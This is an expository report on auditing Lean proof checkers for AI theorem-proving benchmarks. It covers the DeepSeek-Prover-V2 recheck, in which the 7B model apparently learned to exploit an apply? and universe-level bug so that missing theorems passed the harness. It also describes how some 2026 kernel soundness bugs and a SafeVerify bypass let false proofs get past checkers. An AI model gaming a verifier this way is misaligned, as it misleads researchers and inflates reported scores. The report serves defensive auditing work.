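The following table covers each check separately and applies when auditors permit only the three standard axioms. "Extra axiom" includes the axioms that native computation adds.

| Check | Theorem missing | `sorry` or extra axiom | Theorem added without a kernel check | Statement changed by the submission | Tampering during compilation | Kernel bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
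| Compile and read messages | Not reliably | Some uses of `sorry` | No | No | No | No |
| Look up the theorem | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Axiom check | Usually | Yes, if the environment is sound | No | No | No | No |
| lean4checker | No | No | Yes, in most cases | No | No | No |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in imported files | Yes | No | No |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sandbox holds | Only with a second kernel that lacks the bug |

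None of these checks detects a reference statement that was wrong from the start. According to the Lean Language Reference, trusting a proof that Comparator accepts also means assuming that Lean's logic is consistent, that Comparator's code works, and that the kernels don't share a bug.

### The bypass of January 2026

In January 2026, Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, showed that an invalid submission could pass both lean4checker and SafeVerify. Comparator rejected it.

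The flaw could therefore have affected any score that depended on either of those two tools at the time. But Hanson built the example deliberately, and nobody in the thread reported finding the same flaw in a benchmark result. Hanson pointed out that someone could in principle have used the flaw to claim bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a website that used SafeVerify. The site's developer, Vadim Fomin, replied that the site used play money because he hadn't been confident that it was robust.

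GasStationManager released a fix for SafeVerify about five and a half hours after Hanson's post. Scores that SafeVerify certified before the fix need to be rechecked with the fixed version or with Comparator. A note that a result was "verified with SafeVerify" is of limited use unless it gives the version or the date. An auditor also needs the proofs themselves to rerun the check.

Nobody in the thread announced a matching fix for lean4checker. Böving replied that everyday Lean takes shortcuts on the assumption that the user is well-intentioned, and that problems with hostile input are systemic and probably very hard to fix. He thinks external checkers exist to handle such input. This division of labor seems reasonable for mathematicians checking their own work. For a benchmark, a pass from lean4checker is useful supporting evidence, but it shouldn't be enough on its own to accept an AI-generated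 proof.

### Who uses which tool

PutnamBench's maintainers have used SafeVerify to check some of the submissions on their leaderboard, according to SafeVerify's documentation, but it doesn't list which ones. In December 2025, Rute asked George Tsoukalas on the Lean chat whether PutnamBench used Comparator, but the thread contains no reply from him. Readers therefore can't assume that every leaderboard entry has passed the same check.

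Laboratories also differ in how they check proofs. Zhu said in January 2026 that Seed-Prover's team had used neither SafeVerify nor Comparator. For benchmark results, the team looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and nonstandard axioms, then compared the final theorems with the originals. These checks cover most of the flaws in the table but don't include a separate kernel replay. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reports using SafeVerify for experiments whose best setup proved 213 PutnamBench problems.

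Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* provides its prover's proofs of 2025 Putnam problems and a command that reruns them through SafeVerify, so outsiders can repeat the check after a flaw is found. The company also offers a faster checking service with weaker guarantees. Axiom Math's *verify proof* warns that a sufficiently creative adversary could use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof pass. It calls this a known limitation that the company doesn't expect to address, and recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code.

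Sometimes a person has to review the parts of a proof that an external checker can't. Harmonic's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`, which ruled out an ordinary external check. According to Voss's history, Kim Morrison reviewed those uses manually and concluded that they were fine, though a bit scary because they triggered internal errors in Lean.

Lean's benchmark, lean-eval, uses Comparator for every verdict. Under its submission rules, the evaluation system copies only the solver's proof files into a clean version of the problem's workspace, so the solver's changes to the reference statement or settings have no effect.

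Public descriptions of other benchmarks can make a weaker check sound equally strong. Epoch AI writes that scores on ProofBench, a benchmark run by Vals AI, reflect "fully verified formal correctness" because the Lean 4 compiler checks the proofs. A compiler check alone would match only the first row of the table, so anyone relying on such a score would need to know which other checks the harness performs.

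### Time, memory and failed runs

Rechecking a final set of proofs takes little computing time. In October 2025, Böving reported that Comparator took 20 seconds to check a proof of an Erdős problem, using one core of a desktop processor and a downloaded copy of compiled Mathlib. He told Rute that this included rechecking Mathlib in the kernel. Compiling, exporting and reading the files took most of the time. The core comparison and checking code was 176 lines long.

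At 20 seconds per proof, rechecking the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set would take about 81 minutes on one core, and PutnamBench's 672 would take under four hours. These are rough estimates because benchmark proofs vary greatly in length. Axiom Math's proof of problem B5 from the 2025 Putnam, for example, is 1,495 lines long.

Checking every attempt would take far longer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's main PutnamBench run involved 664,576 attempts. If every attempt had compiled and then needed a 20-second check, the checks would have taken about 154 days on one core. Most failed attempts would never reach the slow check, but delays still waste computing time during training because, as Limperg explained, graphics processors sit idle while the checker works. He asked for an option to trust a prepared copy of Mathlib.

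Böving didn't want to add a fast mode to Comparator because he worried that people would say a proof had passed the official tool without specifying which version they meant. Voss suggested that any faster tool should at least have a different name. Rute accepted that the official tool should prioritize certainty, but argued that laboratories also need a fast one, because without it they will unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end. The check used in training may be weaker than the best one available, which is a good reason to run the final proofs through Comparator before publishing a score.

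Memory is a smaller obstacle. The autograder's documentation calls for at least two processor cores and 3 GB of memory for assignments that use Mathlib, because users will otherwise see "inscrutable errors" when the program runs out of memory.

Such failures, like version mismatches, can distort a re-audit if a script counts every unsuccessful run as an invalid proof. James Hanson spent several hours trying to get Comparator to run in January 2026, but it kept reporting that a compiled file had an "incompatible header". Lean's instructions for lean-eval now explain that this error comes from mismatched Lean versions or a file left over from an old version, never from a problem with the proof. After Zhu said that matching releases would make the tool easier to adopt, Morrison arranged for future Lean releases to come with matching versions of Comparator and lean4export. Auditors should still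 run a known good proof through the whole process first, and record crashes separately from rejections.

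## The 2025 recheck of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025. Within a day, readers had found two invalid proofs printed in the paper by Ren and colleagues. Over the next five weeks, volunteers and a benchmark maintainer rechecked both of the paper's main results. They did most of this in the Lean community's public chat thread on the prover, which shows the re-audit almost hour by hour, including mistakes made along the way.

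### The claims of April 2025

The prover came in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each could run in reasoning mode, writing out its thinking before the proof, or in direct mode, writing only Lean code. The larger model in reasoning mode produced both headline results that Ren and colleagues reported, 88.9% on the miniF2F test set and 49 solved PutnamBench problems. The best earlier prover in their comparison had solved eight PutnamBench problems.

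The paper also highlighted a surprising finding about the smaller model. The table shows scores at 1,024 attempts on PutnamBench and on ProofNet, a benchmark of exercises from undergraduate textbooks.

| Model and mode | PutnamBench problems solved | ProofNet test set |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 23 | 24.7% |
| 7B, reasoning | 11 | 29.6% |
| 671B, direct | 16 | 31.2% |
| 671B, reasoning | 49 | 37.1% |

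On ProofNet, the larger model did better than the smaller one, and reasoning helped both. On PutnamBench, the small model solved twice as many problems without reasoning as with it. In direct mode, it also solved more problems than the 671B model, which is almost a hundred times its size. The 671B model had not solved 13 of the small model's 23 problems.

Ren and colleagues discussed this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and suggested that this technique let it solve problems about finite sizes. They printed two such proofs in an appendix and reported a combined total of 62 solved problems.

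In hindsight, the small model's direct score of 23 looks odd. Without the 13 extra problems, it would be 10, close to the model's score of 11 with reasoning. That doesn't prove that all 13 solutions were invalid, but it was a reason to check them before attributing them to a skill.

### Two printed proofs that proved nothing

Wang Jingting, a chat user who had tried the small model and liked it, questioned the two proofs in the appendix less than 20 hours after the thread opened. Both used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing difficult. Jason Rute agreed that something was wrong, because the proof he looked at ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. He wrote that either the PutnamBench statement was faulty or DeepSeek had a buggy harness, in which case its scores might be much too high.

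People normally use `apply?` while writing a proof. It searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal, and the user then replaces the command with the suggested lemma. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for proof search in Lean, treats a leftover `apply?` as equivalent to `sorry` and calls both printed proofs incorrect.

Pietro Monticone ran the two proofs on Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found both incomplete. Marco Dos Santos ran one of them through the Kimina team's proof-checking server, which classified it as using `sorry`. Then Auguste Poiroux checked all of DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.9.0 and found no issues. He thought DeepSeek had probably just made a mistake in its appendix.

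Five minutes later, Monticone mentioned that one of the proofs for the validation set contained `apply?`. Poiroux had missed it because he had repeated the original check on the original software, relying on the same warnings as DeepSeek's harness.

### How the theorem disappeared

When `apply?` can't finish a goal, it lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with a placeholder so that the user can continue with the rest of the proof. In the thread on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Eric Wieser explained that without the placeholder, users would see an annoying error about a goal they were still working on. Thomas Zhu would have preferred the tactic to leave the goal open. Patrick Massot objected to making Lean less pleasant for humans for the sake of AI agents, but Zhu thought the change would help humans too.

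Lean normally inserts a "synthetic" `sorry` after reporting an error, then hides further errors that stem from the same problem. In Lean 4.12.0 and earlier, a failed `apply?` wrongly left this kind of placeholder without first reporting an error. Lean could therefore hide later errors without having shown the user the one that should have explained them.

On its own, this usually did little harm, because Lean still added the theorem to its environment with an incomplete proof and printed its usual warning about `sorry`. Monticone confirmed this on Lean 4.9.0 with a one-line attempt to prove a false statement.

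The proofs that passed also had an unresolved universe level. Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like the "set of all sets". A theorem can leave a level open only if that level appears in its statement. Cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, exist at every level. If a proof about natural numbers uses cardinals without specifying their level, the level stays open but doesn't appear in the statement, so Lean doesn't store the theorem.

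Lean should report that refusal as an error. After a failed `apply?`, it suppressed the error, and because no theorem had been stored, no `sorry` warning appeared either. The build finished normally even though the theorem did not exist. The user RexWang showed that both conditions were necessary by replacing `apply?` with an ordinary `sorry`, which made the error visible again.

In the invalid miniF2F proof, the unresolved level came from a mention of an arbitrary type rather than from cardinals. The problem asks for a proof that n nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n, which follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The submitted proof stated that inequality but used `apply?` where it should have proved it, so the one substantial step was missing.

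Monticone found errors in both printed Putnam proofs that had nothing to do with `apply?`, and Poiroux couldn't get either to compile. Zhu later got the first to pass with no errors or warnings, which makes it the clearest example of the flaw. The second had an indentation error that may have been introduced during typesetting, but nobody in the thread could confirm this because DeepSeek had not released the original files.

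Sources disagree about which versions had the flaw. RexWang and Zhu both gave Lean 4.12.0 as the last affected version, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues said it was fixed in 4.20.0. They may have meant the variant that Zhu found in a later release. The wider range is safer for an auditor who isn't sure, since at worst it means rechecking some proofs unnecessarily.

### The wrong diagnoses

The first clear evidence that Lean itself was at fault came about 16 hours after Wang's message. In the meantime, people in the thread on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 blamed several other things.

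Poiroux first considered the REPL as the cause. The REPL is a program that lets other software send code to Lean and read the output. The REPL's developers had recently fixed bugs in the mode that runs one tactic at a time, but DeepSeek's earlier prover had submitted whole files, so that explanation didn't fit well. He then suspected that the REPL was failing to pass on the `sorry` warning.

Rute, meanwhile, blamed the separate fault in the axiom check, which Lean 4.9.0 didn't have.

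Zhu suggested that the warning had been lost among other messages. A failed `apply?` can print hundreds of suggestions (David Xu got about 800 lines from the miniF2F proof), and the editor VS Code stops displaying messages after 500. Perhaps DeepSeek's software had a similar limit. Poiroux checked the REPL and found that it returned every message. For the same proof, the list included the `sorry` warning on Lean 4.18.0 but not on 4.9.0.

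Zhu then compiled DeepSeek's solutions in a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project without the REPL, and there was still no warning. This ruled out the REPL and the editor as the cause. Within a couple of hours, he had worked out that the universe level mattered too.

These explanations had different implications. A REPL fault would have cast doubt on the results of every laboratory that used the REPL, on any version of Lean, whereas the actual flaw depended on the Lean release. Part of the confusion arose because people tested on whatever version they had installed, or on Lean's website, and saw different symptoms. Reproducing the failure on the exact toolchain, with as little other software as possible, would have avoided most of the argument.

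### Rechecking the 439 miniF2F proofs

DeepSeek had released 217 proofs for the miniF2F test set and 222 for the validation set. Volunteers checked all 439 on DeepSeek's version of Lean or, in Xu's case, on a release candidate for it. They stayed on the old version because many valid proofs broke on newer ones.

| Date (2025) | Person | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Auguste Poiroux | Read Lean's messages | No problem found |
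| May 2 | David Xu | Built every file | One timeout, no `sorry` warning |
| May 2 | RexWang | Axiom check | 438 passed, one theorem missing |
| May 3 | David Xu | Axiom check | 437 passed, two theorems missing |
| May 5–6 | GasStationManager | SafeVerify | 438 passed, one theorem missing |

The two checks that relied on Lean's messages missed the invalid proof. The three that asked for each theorem by name found it.

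Xu's results also contained two false alarms. While browsing the files, he had disabled a line that lifted Lean's time limit, and this caused the timeout. The second missing theorem in his axiom check was mathd_numbertheory_221, a problem about counting the numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. Its proof involved a long calculation that used up all 16 GB of his laptop's memory. RexWang got it to run in a few minutes with about 17.8 GB.

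GasStationManager first had to adapt SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0. He ran the proofs overnight, and the tool reported that the `apply?` theorem was not in the submission. The divisor problem failed to compile for him too, but passed the next day on a machine with more memory.

He made the reference statements for his recheck by replacing the proofs in DeepSeek's own files with `sorry`, so SafeVerify would have missed any statement that was already altered there. He pointed out this weakness himself and considered it acceptable if DeepSeek had added nothing before the theorems.

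Kim Morrison and Rob Lewis also tried Lewis's autograder on the known bad proof. On Lean 4.9.0 it reported a missing declaration, and on 4.15.0 it reported a `sorry`. Rute asked how hard it would be to check the full set this way. Morrison guessed it would take an afternoon but wasn't interested in doing it.

The headline score is still 88.9% (217 of 244) because all the test proofs remained valid. The invalid proof was in the validation set, where the count dropped from 222 to 221, or from 91.0% to 90.6%.

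These rechecks covered only the final miniF2F proofs. Ren and colleagues reported dozens of other scores from the same testing environment, including 82.0% on the miniF2F test set for the 7B model and 59.1% on ProverBench for the 671B model. The flaw could have affected all of them, and nobody in the thread reported rechecking them. The 7B model's scores warrant the most caution because it produced both of the printed exploits.

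### PutnamBench, from 49 to 47

The PutnamBench count took longer to settle because DeepSeek hadn't published the proofs. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, had asked for them minutes after the announcement reached the chat, and he had them by May 5. The next day the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for an accurate number because he was giving a talk in Oxford in about three hours and his slide said "about 40". Rute told him nobody knew, but he expected the final figure to be very close to 49. Only one miniF2F proof had used `apply?`, and both bad Putnam proofs came from the smaller model, while the count of 49 was for the larger one.

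On June 3, Tsoukalas reported his results in the thread on Ren and colleagues' prover. He had run SafeVerify on the proofs for all 49 problems, and every one passed. He had also compared them with proofs in ordinary mathematical language and found two problems whose Lean statements had slight bugs that made them much easier than intended. He sent corrected statements to DeepSeek, and the count became 47 out of 657. He still called it the best result to date "by far".

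DeepSeek therefore lost no points on this benchmark because of the checker flaw. The two points it lost came from faulty problem statements, which SafeVerify doesn't check for. Joseph Myers had asked about faulty statements on the first evening, before anyone had mentioned `apply?`. He also noted that some of the problems the model failed to solve were probably false as stated, so correcting the whole benchmark might add points as well as remove them. He thought this was unlikely to matter much for a model that solved 49 out of 657 problems, though it would for provers that solve 80% or 90% of a benchmark.

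The 13 extra problems credited to the small model weren't part of the 49, and Tsoukalas did not say that he had checked them, so the combined total of 62 has no comparable verification. Zhu suspected that all of the small model's proofs that used `Cardinal.toNat` contained the same error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues confirm this only for the two printed proofs. Including the miniF2F proof, they count at least three that exploit the flaw.

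### What DeepSeek changed in the paper

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof behind its benchmark claims and report any change in the scores. He also asked the team to have Tsoukalas verify the PutnamBench results, to correct the errors in ProverBench, and to use a newer version of Lean for its next prover. The team never replied in the chat. Huajian Xin, who had left before the project was finished, passed on what he knew and explained that his former colleagues rarely discuss their work directly with the public.

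DeepSeek responded by revising the paper, a few weeks before Rute noticed the new version on August 4. GasStationManager compared it with the original and posted the differences in the thread on Ren and colleagues' prover. The original had described the 7B model's success on several PutnamBench problems as a newly discovered skill, but the revised paper acknowledges that the model used the bug to pass them.

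It also describes this behavior as "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's outputs. The first version by Ren and colleagues used the same two words for the larger model's lack of cardinal functions, when using these functions seemed to be something the small model did better. The observation may be correct in both versions, but it covers only one way of triggering the flaw, since the invalid miniF2F proof got its unresolved universe level without cardinals.

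DeepSeek changed the miniF2F results too. GasStationManager found that the invalid proof was no longer in the downloadable archive. In the paper's breakdown of solved problems, the count for one category of algebra problems in the validation set had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17.

He didn't say whether the 49 in the abstract had changed. It probably had, since some later summaries of the paper give 47 out of 658, which combines the corrected count with DeepSeek's original total. Other researchers used the new number. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a rival prover, claims to beat DeepSeek's record of 47 problems by solving 86.

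### Did the larger model also exploit the flaw?

*LeanTree* suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one did not, which would explain why the small model did better on problems involving cardinals. GasStationManager thought that the large model had produced at least one exploit. According to its caption, the table that changed from 18 to 17 lists problems solved by the 671B model, and the correction matches the removal of the invalid file. He took this as evidence that the 671B model had written the proof in that file.

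The rest of the caption makes this less certain. Ren and colleagues write that they collected the validation results throughout "curriculum learning", an earlier stage of training, and then ran the 671B model on the remaining problems. This last step added two solutions, both to problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, so the algebra proof must have been among the 220 collected earlier. Elsewhere they attribute a success rate of 90.2% on the validation set, or 220 of 244 problems, to a system that paired DeepSeek's general-purpose model with a specialized 7B prover. The general model broke each problem into smaller steps, and the 7B prover tried to prove them.

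The invalid proof may have come from a 7B prover, even though it appeared in a table of the 671B model's results. DeepSeek could settle the question from its records but hasn't done so publicly. The evidence supports the claim that DeepSeek credited the larger model with a proof that exploited the flaw, but it is weaker evidence that the larger model wrote one. The 49 PutnamBench proofs that passed SafeVerify suggest that the model didn't depend on the flaw.

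The larger model may well have seen it, though. Proofs accepted during the earlier stage went into the training data for both models, and the harness had accepted this one.

### A flaw learned in training

DeepSeek's previous prover, version 1.5, used the same testing environment, so it could have exploited the same flaw in Lean. But it was trained differently, and Xin said in the thread on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that he had never seen `apply?` in version 1.5's proofs.

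Expert iteration was one of two parts of the new training that could have taught the model to use `apply?`. In each round, the current model attempts problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, and Ren and colleagues add every accepted proof to the next round's training data. Valid proofs of these problems are scarce, so an exploit that passes the checker may be the only accepted proof of its problem. The next model then trains on it as a correct example.

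The other was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. In each round, the model wrote 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, and the training method compared the attempts at a problem with one another. In the method's standard form, the weight given to an attempt is

(reward − average reward of the 32) ÷ standard deviation of the 32 rewards.

Suppose the checker accepts only one of 32 attempts at a hard problem, and that attempt is an exploit. The average reward is 1/32 and the standard deviation is √31/32, so the exploit gets a weight of √31, or about 5.6, and each rejected attempt gets about −0.18. On an easy problem where 31 of the 32 attempts succeed, each success gets only about 0.18. The exploit therefore pushes the model about 31 times as strongly as one of those valid proofs.

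At this stage, DeepSeek used only problems that the model could already solve, which should have made lone exploits less common. But it used the flawed harness to determine which problems counted as solvable.

It is harder to tell whether expert iteration or reinforcement learning was responsible. The paper's heading credited reinforcement learning, but the small model's unusual score came from its direct mode, and the paper describes reinforcement learning mainly as a way to improve the reasoning mode. Direct-mode training relied on proofs from expert iteration, so expert iteration is at least as likely a source.

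The proofs look more like a learned habit than an accident. Converting a natural number to a cardinal and back serves no mathematical purpose, and Zhu remarked that the small model had done it "completely out of the blue". Without the conversion, Lean would have printed the `sorry` warning and the harness would have rejected the proof. Zhu at first thought the combination was a coincidence, but this persuaded him that the model had found and exploited the bug.

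The model could have done all this without understanding what it was doing. In a reply to Rute, GasStationManager wrote that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit once it finds one because, to the model, it is producing correct proofs. He recommended using the safest available checks during training, even if they are slower, rather than trying to repair a model after using up the computing budget. He added that a careful axiom check would have caught this exploit but might not catch the next one.

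Other people proposed narrower defenses. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default, which stops this exploit but not one that uses another tactic. Leni Aniva suggested a Lean setting that forbids new axioms and `sorry` for the rest of a file. Mario Carneiro replied that this would work until the model learned to switch the setting off.

Correcting the scores did not change the released model. More than a year later, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reported that the 7B model was still producing proofs of this kind on Lean 4.9.0. In an attempt at problem B5 from the 1997 Putnam, the model tried ordinary tactics and used `apply?` when they failed. The file compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`. This time the theorem did exist, and an axiom check showed that it depended on the `sorry` axiom. When the researchers deleted the `apply?` branch, the proof no longer compiled.

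## The Lean kernel bugs of 2026

Between July 22 and September 14, 2026, Lean's developers released four versions that fixed soundness bugs. People working with AI models had found at least five of the bugs. Nearly every Lean benchmark score published before then depended on the faulty kernel, so the bugs could have affected it. The bugs differ in whether a proof that exploits them can also get past Comparator, which matters a great deal for a re-audit.

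### Bugs that survive export

Some exploits depend on a program that runs alongside the kernel while Lean compiles the file. These fail when Comparator replays the exported text, because the program is no longer running. Other exploits are part of the definitions and proofs themselves, so the exported text reproduces them and the same kernel makes the same mistake.

The first bug, issue #14484, was of the kind that doesn't survive. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) published the fix in version 4.32.1 on July 22. The bug affected opaque declarations, which are definitions that the rest of the file can't unfold. While working through a proof, Lean uses temporary names called free variables for things like "let n be a number". A finished definition shouldn't contain any, because they refer to nothing outside the proof. According to the version 4.33.0 release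 notes (Lean, 2026), the fix extends to opaque declarations a rule that already covered definitions and theorems.

A malicious metaprogram (code that a file runs inside Lean during compilation) could use this gap to get any false theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean project, a malicious program in that position already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug therefore adds little to an auditor's work. Scores certified by Comparator aren't exposed to it, and harnesses that never replayed proofs separately were already open to simpler attacks.

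### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug got much more attention because it came with a sensational theorem about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it for nearly a century.

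On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes long extracts from the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False on July 28 and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and Lean (2026) released version 4.32.2 the same day. For the three days before that, a working exploit had been public and no Lean release was safe from it.

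The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a tree might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. That definition is nested because the new type, tree, appears inside an existing one, list. To check it, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type it generates, then treats the result as an ordinary definition without nesting.

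The bug occurred when the outer type had a phantom parameter, a parameter that its constructors never use. An example is a list type that takes a label as a parameter but doesn't store it with the data. The kernel dropped the label when it generated the auxiliary type, and it never checked the expression supplied as the label. Someone could supply an expression that broke Lean's typing rules and use it to derive a contradiction.

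Lean's front end does check these arguments, so ordinary source code can't trigger the bug. An exploit has to use a metaprogram that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Unlike the earlier bug, this one doesn't need the metaprogram to run during the final check. The bad expression is part of the definition, so it goes into Comparator's export, and Lean's kernel again fails to check it.

De Moura described this as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. The rules haven't changed, so valid proofs remain valid, and a re-audit only requires a checker that applies those rules properly.

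VulnCheck lists 4.33.0-rc1 as affected, along with the versions before 4.32.2, so a harness on that release candidate still had the bug despite having a higher version number than the repaired release. The advisory rates the severity as medium (6.8 out of 10), and an attacker would need to persuade somebody to build a project or import a malicious package. This rating understates the risk for a benchmark, because a harness routinely builds files from untrusted provers.

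### How the disproof passed nanoda

nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug. It looked at the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a separate fault that stopped it from seeing what was wrong.

The fault involved projections, which are expressions that extract one field from a structure, such as the first number in a pair. A projection names the type of structure it applies to. nanoda didn't verify that name, so an expression could name one type of structure while taking a field from another. Kumar's file put such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, so Lean's kernel accepted the file. nanoda did inspect the expression, but accepted it because it didn't verify the type name.

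Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The disproof therefore passed only an outdated copy of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner attributed the appearance of several such bugs at once to models having recently become strong enough to find them.

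If the model did use Chen's report, a public bug report for one checker could help a prover with internet access fool every harness that hasn't updated. The Lean project recommends that anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs upgrade both Lean and nanoda. As with SafeVerify, a note that a proof passed nanoda needs to include the version number.

### The August and September fixes

The search for similar faults continued after the Collatz episode. Version 4.33.0, released on August 10, included more soundness fixes, and Lean's developers marked whether each one mattered to Comparator users. Of the newly announced bugs, only #14613 did.

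This bug concerned Prop, the part of Lean's type system that contains propositions. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it has to stop people from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, two supposedly equal proofs could give different answers. Types outside Prop don't need this protection. Users can write a type's universe level as a formula, and the kernel failed to recognize some formulas that could work out to Prop.

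Lean 4.32.2 was therefore still unsound despite fixing the Collatz bug, and Comparator could still accept an invalid proof if it ran only Lean's kernel. An auditor who had rechecked scores in the first days of August would have had to repeat the work on August 10 or also run nanoda.

Version 4.34.0, released on September 14, closed three more routes to a proof of False. Lean (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with finding them, and he had used the company's internal models to look for them.

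One of the bugs, #14806, came from how the kernel cached its results. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by calculation. Its test never confirms a false equality, but it sometimes fails to confirm a true one. For example, it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once A, B and C were in the same group, it treated A and C as equal without running the test.

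Although equality is supposed to work this way, the kernel's results now depended on which equalities it had checked earlier, so it could accept an equality in one place and reject it in another. A specially designed file used this inconsistency to create a recursor, the basic rule for defining functions on an inductive type, whose stated type disagreed with how it computed. This led to a proof of False. An OpenAI agent then produced two exploits from the issue. Both nanoda and a newer checker called lean-inductive-models caught the two exploits.

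Bug #14807 also involved deciding whether something was a proposition. When the calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the thing as not a proposition instead of rejecting the expression, so it skipped the rule against taking data out of proofs. nanoda had the same bug and accepted the resulting false proof too, so this time nobody had to combine two bugs to get a false proof past both checkers. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's checker, doesn't have the bug.

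The last bug, #14838, was in how Lean's runtime manages memory, not in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object when none remain. The counter had 32 bits, and a file could make it overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could corrupt the official kernel's data and lead to a proof of False. The same proof might therefore pass on a server but not on a laptop. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

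The table lists the main bugs. Each number refers to a bug report or a fix, whichever Lean's release notes cite.

| Number | Fixed in | Fault | Can it pass Comparator with Lean's kernel alone? | Did nanoda have the same bug? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #14484 | 4.32.1 | Free variables in opaque declarations | No | Not stated |
| #14576 | 4.32.2 | Unchecked arguments in nested inductive types | Yes | No |
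| #14609 | 4.33.0 | Fault in the module system | No | Not stated |
| #14613 | 4.33.0 | Universe levels not recognized as Prop | Yes | No |
| #14616 | 4.33.0 | Clash with the kernel's internal names | No | Not stated |
| #14806 | 4.34.0 | Equality answers that depended on earlier ones | Probably | No |
| #14807 | 4.34.0 | Stuck expressions treated as data | Probably | Yes |
| #14838 | 4.34.0 | Overflow in the memory counter | Unclear | No |

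Lean's account of the last three bugs doesn't mention Comparator. The "probably" entries are based on the fact that nanoda could check the false proofs. Nanoda reads exported files, so those exploits must survive export.

Lean's accounts of these bugs give the version that fixed each one but not the version that introduced it. VulnCheck lists all versions of Lean 4 before the fix as affected by #14576. Auditors should assume the same for the other bugs unless someone shows that a bug was introduced later.

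The Lean version alone may not fully identify the checker. Lean uses an external library, GMP, for arithmetic on very large numbers, and GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases. Lean 4.34.0 cannot be built with those GMP versions, but someone who built an earlier version of Lean from source would need to record the GMP version too.

### What a second checker adds

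The usual argument for an independent checker is that two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is a good argument about accidental errors, but it doesn't cover an adversary, who isn't picking proofs at random. If each of two checkers accepts one in a million invalid proofs by accident, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same invalid proof about once in 10¹² attempts.

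Let A be the set of invalid proofs that the first checker accepts, and B the set that the second accepts. A harness that requires both checkers to accept a proof will accept only the invalid proofs in A ∩ B. If that set is empty, the harness accepts no invalid proofs. Otherwise, an adversary needs to find only one member, so it doesn't help much that the set is tiny compared with A and B. As with a single flawed checker, a prover in training could find one without anyone intending it to.

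The 2026 bugs include an example of each way to reach that set. With #14807, one fault was enough, while Kumar's disproof combined two unrelated faults. They could be combined because Lean's kernel didn't check what was in a certain position, so the file could put whatever triggered nanoda's fault there. Two faults are probably harder to combine when both checkers examine everything but misjudge different expressions, because each checker could then reject the expression that triggers the other's fault.

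De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof had needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. He added that users need current versions of both. By mid-September, #14807 had shown that a single bug could defeat both the official kernel and a current nanoda, so his conclusion now needs qualifying.

How independent two checkers are also depends on how their developers wrote them. lean4lean had the nested-type bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. nanoda is a separate implementation but still shared #14807. Perhaps its developer overlooked the same unusual case, which can happen when two people implement the same rule.

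Still, there is good reason to use more than one kernel. Leaving aside the unclear case, four of the bugs in the table could definitely or probably get past Comparator with Lean's kernel alone. nanoda, with its projection fault fixed, would have stopped three, and lean4lean would apparently have stopped the fourth. The sample is small and includes only bugs that people have found, but no other measure available to a benchmark would have blocked as many.

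Checking proofs also takes little computing time. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares checkers, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of standardized processor time to check all of Mathlib, and nanoda takes 16.

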